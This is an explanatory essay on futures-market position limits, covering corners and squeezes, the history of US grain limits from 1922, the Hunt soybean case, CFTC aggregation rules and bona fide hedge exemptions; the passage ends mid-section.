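# Position limits and concentration caps on individual market participants

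## What position limits are and what harm they are meant to prevent

A position limit is a cap on the number of contracts that one person may hold or control in a futures market. Government regulators set some of these caps, and exchanges set others. Most futures on physical commodities such as wheat, crude oil and copper have position limits, because a single trader with enough contracts can force the price away from the level that supply and demand would give. The US Congress first authorized federal limits in 1936. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an independent agency that Congress created in 1974, now administers them.

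The caps apply to speculators, who trade to profit from price changes. A firm that uses futures to offset a risk in its ordinary business, such as a grain merchant with a full silo, may exceed the caps under an exemption for bona fide hedges.

### Futures contracts and how they end

A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of something at a set price on a later date. Suppose a farmer worries in May that corn will be cheap by winter. The farmer sells one December contract, covering 5,000 bushels, at $5.00 a bushel, and a miller who worries that corn will be expensive buys it. The farmer is now short one contract and the miller is long one. If corn falls to $4.00, the farmer gets $5,000 less for 5,000 bushels of the crop but gains $5,000 on the contract.

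A trader's position is the net number of contracts the trader holds, long or short. Someone who has bought 500 and sold 200 of the same contract is long 300. Open interest is the total number of contracts outstanding in the market. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, but open interest counts only one side, as the cotton cooperative PCCA notes in its glossary. The trade between farmer and miller therefore adds one. If the miller sells the contract to a baker, open interest doesn't change. If the farmer buys the contract back, open interest falls by one.

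The farmer can cancel the short position by buying a December contract from anyone, not only the miller, because a clearing organization acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. Traders call this offsetting, and most contracts end this way, according to the CFTC's *Brief for Appellant Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, a 2013 filing in a lawsuit over its limits. Until a position is closed, each side keeps a deposit, called margin, with its broker. A trader whose losses reduce the deposit gets a margin call, a demand for more money.

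Contracts still open when they expire are settled. In a contract with physical delivery, the short hands over the commodity, usually as a warehouse receipt or shipping certificate, at a place specified in the contract. In a contract with cash settlement, one side pays the other an amount based on a reference price. Settlement happens in the spot month, the last period of a contract's life.

Delivery ties the futures price to the price of real corn. If the December contract trades far above the cash price as it expires, anyone can buy corn, sell the contract and deliver. That works only while corn is available at the delivery point. Deliverable supply is the amount that can be delivered under the contract at ordinary prices, but people disagree about how to count it. In a 1980s wheat case, the CFTC counted grain stored in Kansas City as deliverable supply for a Chicago contract. Craig Pirrong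 (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, objects that the best use of that wheat was export through the Gulf of Mexico, so sellers of the contract would have had to outbid exporters to bring it to Chicago.

Options and swaps often count toward a limit too. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. A swap is an exchange of payments, such as a fixed price for natural gas in return for whatever the market price turns out to be. Many swaps trade over the counter (OTC), meaning privately between two parties rather than on an exchange. To add options to futures, regulators weight each option by how much its price moves when the futures price moves by one unit. In an example from the CFTC's *Futures Glossary*, ten options that each move by 0.20 count as two futures contracts.

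### A corner in numbers

Suppose that 1,000 contracts' worth of corn can be delivered, and that one trader is long 1,300 contracts as the spot month ends. All the other buyers have left the market, so the sellers are short 1,300 contracts in total but can deliver on only 1,000. In this situation, called a corner, the sellers must buy back the other 300 contracts from that trader at whatever price the trader asks.

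The asking price has a ceiling because a trapped seller can still haul corn in from farther away. Pirrong's account of corners rests on the cost of doing so, which rises because the more corn the holder demands, the farther the next bushel has to travel. If distant corn can reach the warehouse for $6.00 a bushel when the ordinary price is $5.00, the trader, who bought at $5.00, can ask for just under $6.00 and make nearly $1.5 million on the 300 contracts. But the trader has also taken delivery of 5 million bushels at $5.00 and has to sell them where the high price has drawn in extra corn. A fall of 30 cents below $5.00 wipes out the gain. Traders call this step "burying the corpse", and it has ruined people. Joseph Leiter's wheat corner of 1898 failed because more grain arrived than he expected, and Pirrong puts BP's 2004 propane corner in the same class.

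A squeeze is similar to a corner but milder. In this case the trader is long only 700 contracts, but a frozen river cuts deliverable supply from 1,000 to 400, so 300 sellers again cannot deliver. The trader did not cause the shortage and does not control the supply, yet can exploit the shortage.

People sell to a trader who is planning a corner because they don't know about the plan. If they did, they would charge the cornered price from the start, and the scheme would lose money. Busy markets make such a plan easy to hide. Pirrong reports that in 1989 the Italian agribusiness group Ferruzzi built a position in Chicago soybean futures equal to five times deliverable supply while doing less than one percent of the trading in the contract. Contracts are among the most vulnerable to corners when hedgers around the world use them but delivery takes place in a single local market that has shrunk.

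Corners were once common in the United States, where Pirrong documents 124 corners and squeezes between 1867 and 1921. Corners hurt the trapped sellers and also cause wasteful shipping. During the cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English mills shipped cotton from Liverpool back to America to profit from the high price, then shipped it home when the corner ended. In 1989, barges carried soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago while elevators there were loading soybeans to go down it. Corners also hurt hedgers, because the futures price stops tracking the price of their own crop.

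### What a limit does to the arithmetic

A limit of 25 percent of deliverable supply would cap each trader in the example at 250 contracts. A trader at the cap could demand 250 contracts' worth of corn from a market that has 1,000, so sellers could find enough corn to deliver and the trader could not corner the market.

A position limit prevents a squeeze only if two assumptions hold. First, the estimate of supply must be right. If the river freezes and only 200 contracts' worth of corn remains available, a trader who legally holds 250 contracts can squeeze the sellers of the last 50. Second, the trader must not already own most of the corn. A limit on futures caps contracts but not holdings of the commodity itself, so a trader who owns 800 of the 1,000 units in storage and is long 250 contracts leaves sellers only 200 units to deliver, and they again fall 50 short.

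The cap also does not stop traders who work together. Six traders at the 250-contract limit hold 1,500 contracts, but the market can deliver only 1,000. Sellers of the other 500 are trapped, which is more than the lone trader managed without any cap. If the six are rivals, the danger is much smaller, since sellers need to buy back only 500 contracts and can play one holder off against another. If they have an agreement, they are in effect one trader with a position six times the limit. A limit would be close to useless without aggregation, which is why the CFTC adds together accounts under common ownership or control, and also unrelated accounts that act under an express or implied agreement.

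### Three harms

Regulators cite three harms, the first of which is manipulation at delivery or settlement. A corner is one example, but traders with short positions can manipulate prices too. In 1955 and 1956 the speculator Vincent Kosuga sold onion futures heavily, bought up onions and delivered so many to Chicago that at one point they were worth less than their bags. Limits therefore cap net short positions as well as net long ones. Cash settlement does not remove the problem, because a trader can manipulate the reference price instead.

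The second harm is the pressure a trader puts on prices while building a large position, which can occur without a delivery date or bad intent. Someone buying tens of thousands of contracts has to offer higher and higher prices to attract sellers. The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US futures statute, refers to speculation that causes "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes" in price. When the CFTC required exchanges to adopt limits in 1981, it argued that a market's capacity to absorb very large positions "is not unlimited".

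This is the weakest of the three arguments for a cap, because a price that moves is not necessarily wrong. A trader who correctly foresees a poor harvest should push the price up, and Pirrong reserves the word manipulation for conduct that distorts prices rather than merely moving them. Critics of speculation also usually object to the combined effect of all speculators, as Senate investigators did in 2006 when they suggested that speculation had added as much as $20 to $25 to a $70 barrel of oil. A position limit restricts the size of each trader's position but not the number of traders.

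The third harm is the disorderly sale of a large position. A speculator long 20,000 corn contracts loses $5 million for every five-cent fall in the price. After a bad week, the speculator gets margin calls and has to sell in a hurry, which drives the price lower and triggers margin calls for other holders. The CFTC had this in mind when it proposed its rule in December 1980, after the silver market collapsed. It reasoned that smaller positions would reduce the chance of price swings growing worse when a holder had to sell abruptly. I think this argument is stronger than the one about price pressure, because a forced sale reflects little information about the harvest.

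### Four tools

A hard limit is the largest position a trader may hold without an exemption, and exceeding it is a violation whatever the trader intended. Hard limits bear on all three harms, and regulators set them lowest in the spot month, when a corner is possible. The federal limit for Chicago corn is 1,200 contracts in the spot month and 57,800 at other times, according to the CFTC's guide to the current rules, *Position Limits for Derivatives*. A limit that is too low also does harm, because hedgers need speculators to trade with. Congress therefore told the agency to leave enough trading for hedgers and protect the market's role in finding prices, as well as to curb manipulation and excessive speculation. The exemption for hedgers is another weakness. Large commercial firms can often claim it, and by Pirrong's account they carried out most of the major corners of recent decades.

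An accountability level is a position size at which an exchange can start to question a trader. Under the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), the final rule behind the current limits, the exchange can require the trader to explain the position, stop adding to it or reduce it in an orderly way. Exceeding the level is not itself a violation. The CFTC began to let exchanges use these levels in place of limits in the 1990s, at first for financial contracts and later for some heavily traded physical commodities, generally outside the spot month. Accountability levels suit the risks of price pressure and disorderly selling, because the right position size depends on current market conditions. Their effectiveness depends on whether the exchange asks in time and is willing to order the trader to stop adding to the position or reduce it.

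Large-trader reporting requires traders or their brokers to report positions above a set size every day, by commodity and delivery month, but it does not cap those positions. Reporting prevents no harm by itself, but an exchange can hardly enforce a limit or an accountability level if it cannot see positions. Reporting also weakens the secrecy that a corner needs, but only by showing positions to the authorities. The public sees only weekly totals for broad groups of traders, so sellers who are about to be trapped still cannot see who holds the other side.

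Punishment after the fact targets manipulation. US law has prohibited corners in grain futures since the 1920s, Congress made manipulation a felony in 1968, and injured traders can sue. Investigators have better evidence afterwards than an exchange has during a price spike, including whether the price collapsed once the corner ended. But they usually have to prove intent, and a trader who merely bought too much and sold in a panic may have committed no offense. In 2017, Pirrong could find only one manipulation case that the CFTC had won in court, and it did not involve a corner.

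### Position limits and price limits

Futures exchanges also impose daily price limits, which newcomers often confuse with position limits. A daily price limit caps how far a contract's price may move in one trading session, and it applies to all traders, whatever the size of their positions. The effect of reaching the limit varies by product, according to *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* by CME Group, which runs the main Chicago futures exchanges. Some markets pause and then reopen with a wider range, while grain futures have a hard limit for the day. For US stock index futures, CME Group sets successive limits at 7, 13 and 20 percent.

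A price limit gives traders more time, which helps when they are selling in a panic and need a night to find cash or buyers. It does little to stop a corner. If corn could rise by at most 30 cents a day, the trader with 1,300 contracts would need four sessions to push the price from $5.00 to $6.00, and the sellers of 300 contracts would be just as short of corn on the fourth day as on the first. A price limit can even make a large position harder to exit, because once the price has fallen to the day's limit and nobody will buy there, the holder has to wait for the next session to sell.

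## The first limits: US grain futures, 1922 to the 1970s

The US government first limited futures trading during the First World War. In 1917 it suspended wheat futures, and the Food Administration, led by Herbert Hoover, secured a voluntary limit of 500,000 bushels on trading in corn futures. Hoover later testified that the limit had worked without manipulation or much harm to hedging, according to *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010), a history by the CFTC's general counsel.

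Grain prices collapsed after the war. Many farmers blamed speculators, especially short sellers, and wanted limits back. Hoover agreed, telling a House committee in 1921 that small speculative trades neutralize each other but that a trader holding a dominant amount can use it to manipulate the market. The exchanges answered that regulation would drive speculators away and make hedging harder. In May 1921 the House passed a bill requiring exchanges to limit speculative trading, but the Senate rejected that requirement.

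Congress enacted the rest in August 1921 as the Future Trading Act, which put a tax of 20 cents a bushel on grain futures traded outside licensed exchanges. The Supreme Court struck the law down in May 1922 as a misuse of the taxing power. Four months later Congress passed the Grain Futures Act, which had nearly the same text but relied on the power to regulate interstate commerce. An exchange now needed a federal license, had to act against manipulation and false market reports, and had to keep records. The government still had no power to cap anyone's position.

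### What the regulator could see

Under the 1922 Act, the Grain Futures Administration, a new office in the Department of Agriculture, began collecting daily reports on large traders' positions in June 1923. The reporting threshold was 500,000 bushels for several years, 100,000 at certain times, and 200,000 from late 1933.

The record has gaps because the Secretary of Agriculture suspended the reports twice. The 1927 suspension followed complaints from the exchanges that reporting lowered grain prices by scaring off speculators who would otherwise buy. *"Evil" Speculators?* (Iorgulescu, Pütz and Siklos, 2022) recounts that the agency soon concluded reporting had no such effect.

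Traders could also hide their positions. Arthur Cutten, the most notorious large speculator of the period, wrote in 1932 that the scrutiny of government clerks was "galling beyond my powers of expression". He spread his trades over 32 accounts at seven firms, in the names of friends and relatives, and kept each account at or below 495,000 bushels. At one point he was short about 7 million bushels of wheat. The routine reports were therefore least reliable for the traders who most worried the agency, though they improved for limited periods when Congress specifically authorized an inquiry.

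### Wheat in 1925

The most important inquiry followed a sharp swing in wheat prices. Wheat rose from about $1.10 a bushel in June 1924 to $2 in late January 1925, then fell by more than 50 cents in March. Millers, grain merchants and consumers complained, and the Senate asked for an investigation. In May 1925 the Secretary of Agriculture, William Jardine, announced that there had been wrongful manipulation but that he lacked definite evidence for convictions, according to a cable in the Hawera Star's *Wheat Market* (1925).

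In its 1926 report, the agency found no concerted effort to manipulate the market. It blamed the "wide and erratic" price swings mainly on heavy trading by a limited number of professionals, and singled out five who had each traded more than 2 million bushels. The Federal Trade Commission, which had been studying the grain trade for years, similarly concluded that year that a large enough trader disturbs the market whether or not he means to. It recommended capping each trader's open position but exempting hedgers, because hedges are "self-limiting" in quantity.

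These two reports moved the argument from a trader's intent to a trader's size. That suited an agency with little power to punish. A flaw in the 1922 Act made it hard to prosecute a major offense after it had ended, and Cutten won on this point in the Supreme Court in 1936.

### Did large traders move the price?

*Grain Prices and the Futures Market* (Hoffman, 1941), a 15-year survey by an economist who had worked with the regulator since 1924, gives the fullest account of the agency's evidence. Thousands of people speculated in wheat in early 1925, but only 302 reached positions of 100,000 bushels. Together these 302 held 32.8 percent of all long positions and 12.8 percent of short ones. Eight of them held 2 million bushels or more at some point.

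For 1925 and 1926, Hoffman added up the large purchases and sales that leading speculators made in Chicago wheat futures each day, and checked whether the price moved in the same direction as their net trade. His counts are cumulative, so a day with a 5-million-bushel trade also appears among the days above 500,000. Separating the days by trade size makes the pattern clearer.

| Net trade by leading speculators that day (bushels) | Days | Days the price moved the same way | Share |
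|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1 million | 123 | 68 | 55% |
| 1 to 2 million | 126 | 86 | 68% |
| 2 to 3 million | 61 | 48 | 79% |
| 3 to 5 million | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 5 million or more | 23 | 21 | 91% |

*Calculated from the counts in Hoffman.*

The result is little better than chance below a million bushels, but hard to attribute to chance above 2 million. On March 13, 1925, one trader sold 3 million bushels and the price fell by more than 14 cents.

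Hoffman explains how a big order could move the price. A broker with 500,000 bushels to buy would bid in the trading pit for perhaps 50,000 at a time, which raised the price unless sellers kept pace. Other traders noticed the buying, guessed who was behind it and bought too, or raised their asking prices. The effect could fade if enough small traders took the other side. Small speculators as a group usually did, contrary to their reputation, selling as prices rose and buying as they fell.

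Hoffman argues that the big speculators were not simply good at predicting prices, because anyone who could see a rise coming would have bought the day before, at a better price. He adds that four of the five biggest traders in early 1925 misjudged the market. These are good arguments against foresight, but daily totals cannot show whether the speculators' trades moved the price. Speculators who bought on bad crop news in the morning along with everyone else, or because the price was already climbing, would produce the same table.

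The pattern was also weaker at other times. In 1927, wheat prices moved with the net trade on 62 of the 118 days when that trade was at least 500,000 bushels (53 percent), though they still did so on 74 percent of the days when it was at least 2 million. After 1929, many of the big speculators had lost their fortunes or were less eager to trade. So few held even 500,000 bushels in 1935 to 1938 that Hoffman had to lower his threshold for a large speculator to 200,000. Prices stayed volatile without them. In July 1936, during a drought, corn rose 30 cents a bushel while the leading speculators bought only 2 million bushels.

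Modern statistical evidence gives the regulator less support. Iorgulescu and Pütz (2025), in *Does speculation increase volatility in grain futures markets?*, tested interwar Chicago data for Granger causality, meaning whether past values of one series help to predict another. Volatility helped to predict speculators' activity but not the reverse, which suggests that speculators came to markets that were already turbulent.

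This does not quite refute Hoffman, because a test of whether today's trading predicts later volatility can miss a price move that trading causes within the day. The 2022 paper by Iorgulescu and colleagues also found no sign that speculators amplified volatility, but its data on traders' wheat positions begin in 1935, a decade after the episode that started the argument. Very large trades, made quickly, probably moved wheat prices in 1925 and 1926. The data do not show that speculators as a class made grain prices more volatile, and they offer little evidence about a large position that a trader builds slowly and then holds.

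### The 1936 Act and the 1938 order

The 2-million-bushel figure came from the 1926 report and stayed in the proposals that followed. Senator Arthur Capper introduced bills to cap positions in every Congress from 1925 to 1931. J. W. T. Duvel, head of the Grain Futures Administration, asked for a limit of 2 million bushels in 1931 and complained that single traders sometimes accounted for 8, 10 or even 15 percent of a day's trading.

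Because of the Depression, the idea of limits gained the votes it had lacked. Farm prices had collapsed, and in 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to restrict purely speculative use of the exchanges. The Chicago Board of Trade still objected to any limits on speculation. Its witness wanted the exchange's own committee to hold the power that the bill would give the government, because "we think we can do a better job."

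Holbrook Working, the leading academic analyst of futures markets, who at times collaborated closely with the agency, raised a deeper objection. He thought that speculators tend to follow hedgers' demand and can help prices reflect economic fundamentals. He considered tighter trading rules counterproductive, according to Berdell and Choi (2018) in *Clashing Analyses of Speculation and the Early Regulation of US Futures Markets*. He tried to persuade the Secretary of Agriculture to use discretion instead, guided by the price differences between neighboring delivery months.

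In June 1936 Congress amended the Grain Futures Act and renamed it the *Commodity Exchange Act*. In Section 4a, Congress declared excessive speculation a burden on interstate commerce if it caused sudden or unreasonable price changes. It directed the Commodity Exchange Commission, made up of three cabinet members, to set the limits it found necessary to "diminish, eliminate, or prevent" that burden, but exempted bona fide hedges. Congress also closed the gap that had saved Cutten, so that the government could prosecute manipulation after the event.

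The commission held a hearing on grain limits on December 1, 1937, and issued its order in December 1938. The order covered wheat, corn, oats, barley, rye, flaxseed and grain sorghums. It barred anyone from holding a speculative position of more than 2,000,000 bushels in any one grain, whether in a single delivery month or in all months combined. It also barred anyone from buying or selling more than that amount in a day. This daily limit lasted until 1979.

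The commission based its limit on a finding that trading by a person with a speculative position above 2,000,000 bushels "tends to cause sudden and unreasonable fluctuations" that supply and demand did not warrant. The CFTC quoted this passage in its 2013 brief because lawyers were disputing whether the word "necessary" in the 1936 Act required the agency to prove a need for each limit. Berkovitz reads the early orders as preventive, meaning that the commission judged limits were needed without finding that excessive speculation had already done the damage the Act described.

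The evidence supports the daily trading limit better than the position limit. Hoffman's strongest results concern how much speculators bought or sold in a day, but a trader can build a 2-million-bushel position through small daily trades over a month. The commission relied on price pressure rather than the danger of corners, although Hoffman's survey records a corner in the September 1937 corn contract, which expired about two months before the hearing.

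Using the same limit for every grain was also crude. Over the 15 years that Hoffman surveyed, the limit of two million bushels, or 400 contracts, was less than 2 percent of average open interest in Chicago wheat but about 3.6 percent in corn.

The cap probably restrained almost no one at first. Few speculators in the late 1930s held positions anywhere near it, and Iorgulescu and colleagues found no sizeable reaction in grain prices when it took effect. We can infer little from this about how a cap would have affected the market in 1925.

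### From grain to other farm products

The 1936 Act applied only to commodities it listed. Congress added cotton, butter, eggs, potatoes, rice and millfeeds to the grains in 1936, wool tops (combed wool ready for spinning) in 1938, soybeans, fats and oils in 1940, and wool in 1954. *Futures Trading Under the Commodity Exchange Act, 1946-1954* (Mehl, 1954) lists the 20 commodities that had futures trading under the Act in December 1954, all of which were farm products or made from them.

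The commission did not set position limits for every commodity on the list. It limited cotton in 1940, soybeans in 1951, and fats and oils in 1953, and it also set limits for lard, onions, eggs and potatoes, but never for butter or wool. It later suspended enforcement of the fats and oils limits, then revoked them in 1968. Livestock had no federal limits because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had set its own for pork bellies, cattle and hogs before Congress put those contracts on the list in 1968.

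The 1936 Act allowed limits on "trading" but did not mention positions. A scandal in the salad oil market in 1963 exposed doubt over whether the government could enforce a limit on how much a trader held, rather than how much the trader bought or sold in a day. Congress amended the Act in 1968 to make clear that the government could.

### Why metals and financial futures had no federal cap

Silver and copper futures had traded in New York since 1933, but the 1936 Act did not cover them because Congress had based it on a grain statute, in response to farmers' complaints. Congress also left the Department of Agriculture to administer the Act. As a result, no federal agency could limit the size of a silver position.

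Congress removed that obstacle in 1974. The conference report on the *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974* (1974) states the aim of regulating "all agricultural and other commodities traded on exchanges". The new CFTC thus gained power over metals and the currency and interest-rate futures that exchanges were starting to offer. Congress was already worried about silver. The Senate Agriculture Committee suggested hearings on the proper speculative limits for it, and the conferees wanted effective regulation from the first day.

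The CFTC kept the farm limits it had inherited and added none for metals. When it licensed gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium futures in 1975, none had a position limit, federal or private. Shortly after the 1974 law passed, the outgoing regulator asked the two main silver exchanges for information on their large traders, and both refused.

In 1976 an advisory committee to the agency found caps of limited usefulness and recommended better surveillance instead, so that traders would close their positions in an orderly way as contracts expired. But a year later the agency's own economists argued that a large enough position could affect the price, and that markets open to such influence should have limits. The commissioners considered a cap for silver in 1977 and voted against it. They changed their position only with the 1981 rule, after the silver collapse.

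## Whose positions count, and what counts as hedging: soybeans in 1977 and after

A trader at a position limit can try to get around it by opening an account in a son's name or by describing a speculative position as a hedge. Aggregation rules are needed to prevent the first, and rules on bona fide hedges to prevent the second.

### The Hunt family's soybeans

The main American ruling on splitting positions is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1979), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Since 1971 the limit on soybean futures had been 3 million bushels, or 600 contracts. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers who ran the Hunt Energy Corporation, entered the market in mid-1976, and by August each had bought up to the limit. Early in 1977 the brothers each made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker, in nearly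 identical amounts and at nearly identical prices. A company employee prepared statements that combined their holdings.

The brothers then began to buy through their children. On February 25, Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels of May soybeans in the name of his son Houston. Six days later he ordered another 750,000 for accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children did not have enough money for these trades, so he advanced it without interest. William Herbert Hunt's son Douglas bought July soybeans, both for himself and through a family company, partly with his father's money. By April 14 the family held more than 23 million bushels in the May, July and August contracts, nearly eight times the limit.

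The brothers had also sold contracts for the next harvest, which reduced the family's net position. Those sales could not bring the family under the limit, because it also applied to each delivery month separately and the family held 10.8 million bushels for May alone.

The CFTC sued on April 28 and published the family's positions at the same time. The Hunts replied that they had traded separately. They also argued that the limit was invalid, because nobody had shown a link between large traders' positions and soybean prices.

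The appeals court rejected both arguments. Most of the Hunts' studies and testimony came after the government set the limit in 1971, and the judges would not let a defendant defeat an established rule with later evidence that it was unwise. They also ruled that the matching trades, the combined statements and the fathers' money supported the trial judge's finding that the family had acted together. The CFTC did not have to prove that the Hunts meant to move the price or even to exceed the limit. The court quoted a 1968 Senate report, which said an excessive position could break the law "regardless of how or when or for what purpose such position was created."

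The appeals court ordered an injunction against future violations, which the trial judge had refused. It also told the trial judge to reconsider whether the family should give up its profits, though nobody had yet worked out how to calculate them.

Howard Markey, the third judge on the panel, accepted the finding of a violation but called the evidence of an agreement "feeble". Some of the children had sold while their fathers bought. The family had reported all its trades on time, its net long position was less than 2 percent of the market, and the CFTC had conceded that the family's trading had not affected the price of soybeans. Markey worried that if the CFTC did not have to prove some kind of understanding, it could add up any two traders' positions afterwards and declare a violation.

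The case established that the CFTC can enforce a cap without showing harm, but because of the concession about prices, it offers no evidence that the soybean cap prevented harm.

### Which positions a trader must add together

Also in 1979, the CFTC published a policy that set 10 percent ownership as the threshold for adding accounts together. The current version is *Aggregation of Positions* (2016). It at first covered nine farm commodities, and since 2022 it has also covered the energy and metals contracts now subject to the agency's position limits.

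To check a position against the limit, a trader adds up the contracts in his or her own accounts and in any account whose trading he or she controls, even without owning any of it. The trader also adds the whole position of any firm in which he or she owns 10 percent or more, not just a proportional share, even without any say over the firm's trades. If the trader has an express or implied agreement with other people, their positions count too, and it was under this provision that the Hunts were over the limit.

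A separate provision covers funds that follow "substantially identical trading strategies". An investor in several such funds must add up its proportional share of each fund's position, however small its stakes. Otherwise someone could avoid the 10 percent test by buying 9 percent of many copies of the same fund.

The CFTC's reason for the 10 percent line is that a smaller stake in an account that someone else trades gives the owner little control. A fixed line also spares the agency from investigating who controls every account in the market.

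The rule has exemptions for businesses that operate independently. An owner of 10 percent or more, even a sole owner, can leave out the owned firm's positions if the two meet five conditions:

- Neither knows the other's trading decisions.
- They trade with separately developed systems.
- Written procedures and separate premises keep each from seeing the other's trades.
- They share no employees who control trading decisions.
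- Their risk-management systems do not reveal trades or strategy to the other's traders.

An investor in a commodity pool, a fund that trades futures with many people's money, usually doesn't have to count the pool's positions toward the investor's own limit. The exceptions are investors who help run the pool and those who own at least 25 percent of a pool whose operator is exempt from registration. A bank or insurer that hands client accounts to an independent manager can leave out the positions the manager trades, except in the spot month of a contract with physical delivery.

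### A parent company and two funds

Suppose a parent company holds 500 corn contracts in the spot month, when the limit is 1,200. It also has stakes in Fund A, which holds 600 contracts, and Fund B, which holds 900. Both funds are companies that trade their own capital, so the special rules for commodity pools do not apply.

| Parent's relationship to the funds | Contracts the parent must count | Within the limit? |
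|---|---|---|
| Owns 40% of A and 8% of B, controls neither | 500 + 600 = 1,100 | Yes |
| Raises its stake in B to 12% | 500 + 600 + 900 = 2,000 | No |
| Owns 40% of A and 8% of B, but its staff direct B's trades | 500 + 600 + 900 = 2,000 | No |
| Owns 40% of A and 12% of B, and meets the five conditions with both | 500 | Yes |

The second row shows how blunt the ownership test is. The parent is 800 contracts over the limit, although its financial interest in the three positions is only 848 (500, plus 40 percent of 600, plus 12 percent of 900). In the last row, each company has its own limit of 1,200, so together the three could hold 3,600.

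### The filings that nobody makes

Under the 2016 rule, a firm that relies on the ownership exemption must file a notice explaining why it qualifies, with a senior officer's certification. CFTC staff suspended this requirement in February 2017, days before the rule took effect, and replaced it that August with narrower terms in *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017). In a no-action letter like this one, staff promise not to recommend enforcement against firms that meet stated conditions.

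A firm now files a notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asks for one. It has five business days to reply, and the notice has to cover only the account in question. The letter also weakened the substance of the rule. An owner has to be walled off only from the owned firm's derivatives trading, not from its dealings in the physical commodity. The owner certifies that it does not control that trading, whereas the original rule would have required it to certify that it could not. Investors in funds with substantially identical strategies need not add the funds' positions together unless they willfully use the funds to get around the limits.

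Staff have renewed the relief several times. The 2025 renewal, letter 25-21, lasts until a new rule on the subject takes effect, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). The CFTC acknowledged in *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) that market participants do not submit the reports, and it called its own estimates of the paperwork "hypothetical".

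The futures industry has a reasonable case against the filings. Its trade association told CFTC staff in 2017 that some firms would have to list hundreds or thousands of companies, many of which never trade futures. Several exchanges already asked for notices only when they needed them, and told the staff that this worked well. Three financial trade associations argued in their request for the latest extension that the full requirements would add substantial costs "with no discernible benefit to the Commission" (FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG, 2025).

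### A grain elevator's hedge

A trader can also exceed a cap lawfully by hedging. The CFTC rewrote its definition of a bona fide hedge in 2021, as part of a wider revision of the federal limits. A hedge in a physical commodity must now meet three conditions:

- It is a temporary substitute for a transaction that the firm has made or will make in the physical market.
- It is economically appropriate for reducing price risk in a commercial business.
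- It arises from a possible change in the value of something the firm owns, owes or provides, or expects to.

Suppose an elevator company has bought 10 million bushels of corn at $5.00 a bushel and plans to sell it in the spring. It sells 2,000 futures contracts, which cover the same amount, so a gain on the futures would make up for a fall in the price of corn. The contracts pass the test because they stand in for a later sale, reduce a price risk and match corn that the company owns. The company can hold all 2,000 in the spot month, although the cap is 1,200.

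The exemption covers only the contracts that hedge, and the elevator's other contracts count toward the cap. If it sold 3,000 contracts, the 1,000 beyond its hedge would be speculative, which is within the cap. If it sold 3,500, it would have 1,500 speculative contracts and would be in violation.

If the company has already promised 8 million of its bushels to a mill at a fixed price, only 2 million are exposed to a fall in price, which would justify a hedge of 400 contracts. The 2021 rule nevertheless lets a firm measure risk on a gross basis, treating its whole inventory as a risk to hedge, if it has done so consistently over time and is not trying to evade the limits.

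### Purchases that a firm expects to make

A hedge of something that has not happened yet is harder to check. A cattle feeder that expects to need 10 million bushels of corn can buy 2,000 contracts to protect itself from a price rise. The CFTC's older definition allowed such hedges for up to twelve months of needs. In a contract's last five trading days, the buyer could hold only enough for that month and the next.

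The 2021 rule dropped the federal restriction on those last five days and let exchanges decide whether to have one. It also began to count "anticipated merchandising" as a hedge, which covers a merchant who expects to buy a commodity and resell it. Merchants face a price risk on business they have planned, and the CFTC wanted the definition to fit common commercial practice. But a merchant's plan is harder to check than a feedlot's need for corn, which an inspector can roughly estimate from the number of cattle, and the plan can change overnight. A merchant who buys 2,000 contracts and then drops the plan has a speculative long position that may be large enough to squeeze the market.

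Firms do not need the CFTC's approval before using either of these hedges, but they need an exemption from the exchange's own limit. They generally give the exchange information about their physical business once a year, and the monthly federal report of such holdings no longer exists. Exchanges therefore have to judge whether a forecast is honest, often from information that is months old.

### Banks and index swaps

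An investor such as a pension fund may want to profit from rising commodity prices without trading futures itself. A bank can sell it an index swap, which pays the fund the return on a basket of commodities. The bank would lose money on the swap if prices rose, so it buys futures in each commodity to offset the loss. These futures reduce a real risk for the bank, but neither the bank nor the pension fund buys or sells the physical commodities.

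The CFTC's older definition said that a hedge "normally" substitutes for a transaction in the physical market. In 1987 the agency took this word to mean that some hedges need no connection to the physical market. Its staff then gave swap dealers "risk management" exemptions, which let them exceed the federal caps on farm commodities outside the spot month.

The current cap on corn outside the spot month is 57,800 contracts, so an investor that wanted exposure equal to 100,000 contracts could not buy them on the exchange as a speculator. Under the old exemption, it could have bought a swap from a bank, and the bank could have bought the 100,000 futures. The price pressure would have been the same as if the investor had bought them directly. The investor would not have broken any limit either, because federal limits did not cover swaps at the time.

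Congress removed the word "normally" from the statute in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US financial reform law. The CFTC concluded that every hedge in a physical commodity must now be connected to producing, selling or using that commodity, and ended the exemptions on January 1, 2023. Banks can still exceed the cap to cover a swap with a customer who is hedging, such as a cattle feeder worried about the price of corn.

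Cotton merchants and other agricultural businesses supported the change, saying that the banks' positions distorted prices. Swap dealers, the exchange operator ICE and the asset manager PIMCO opposed it, arguing that it would greatly reduce trading in the market. Some critics added that Congress had deleted "normally" without writing "always". The CFTC left the dispute about prices unresolved, saying that under its reading of the statute it could not have kept the exemption even if it had wanted to.

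Ending the exemption may have had only a modest effect. The advocacy group Better Markets, which supported the change, pointed out that the CFTC was raising the caps at the same time. The new rule is also poorly targeted, because it can restrict a bank whose clients are all small. If 20 pension funds each wanted 5,000 contracts, all of them could buy futures directly and stay well under the cap, but a bank that served all 20 would need 100,000 and exceed it. Limiting each client's swap exposure would have restricted a single large investor but not the 20 small ones.

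### Splitting positions and binding strangers together

Aggregation rules can fail in the same two ways. If they are too narrow, one owner can divide a position among several companies. The five conditions are meant to prevent this, and they do if each company does not know what the others are doing. But if the separation exists only on paper, the owner in effect has a separate limit for each company.

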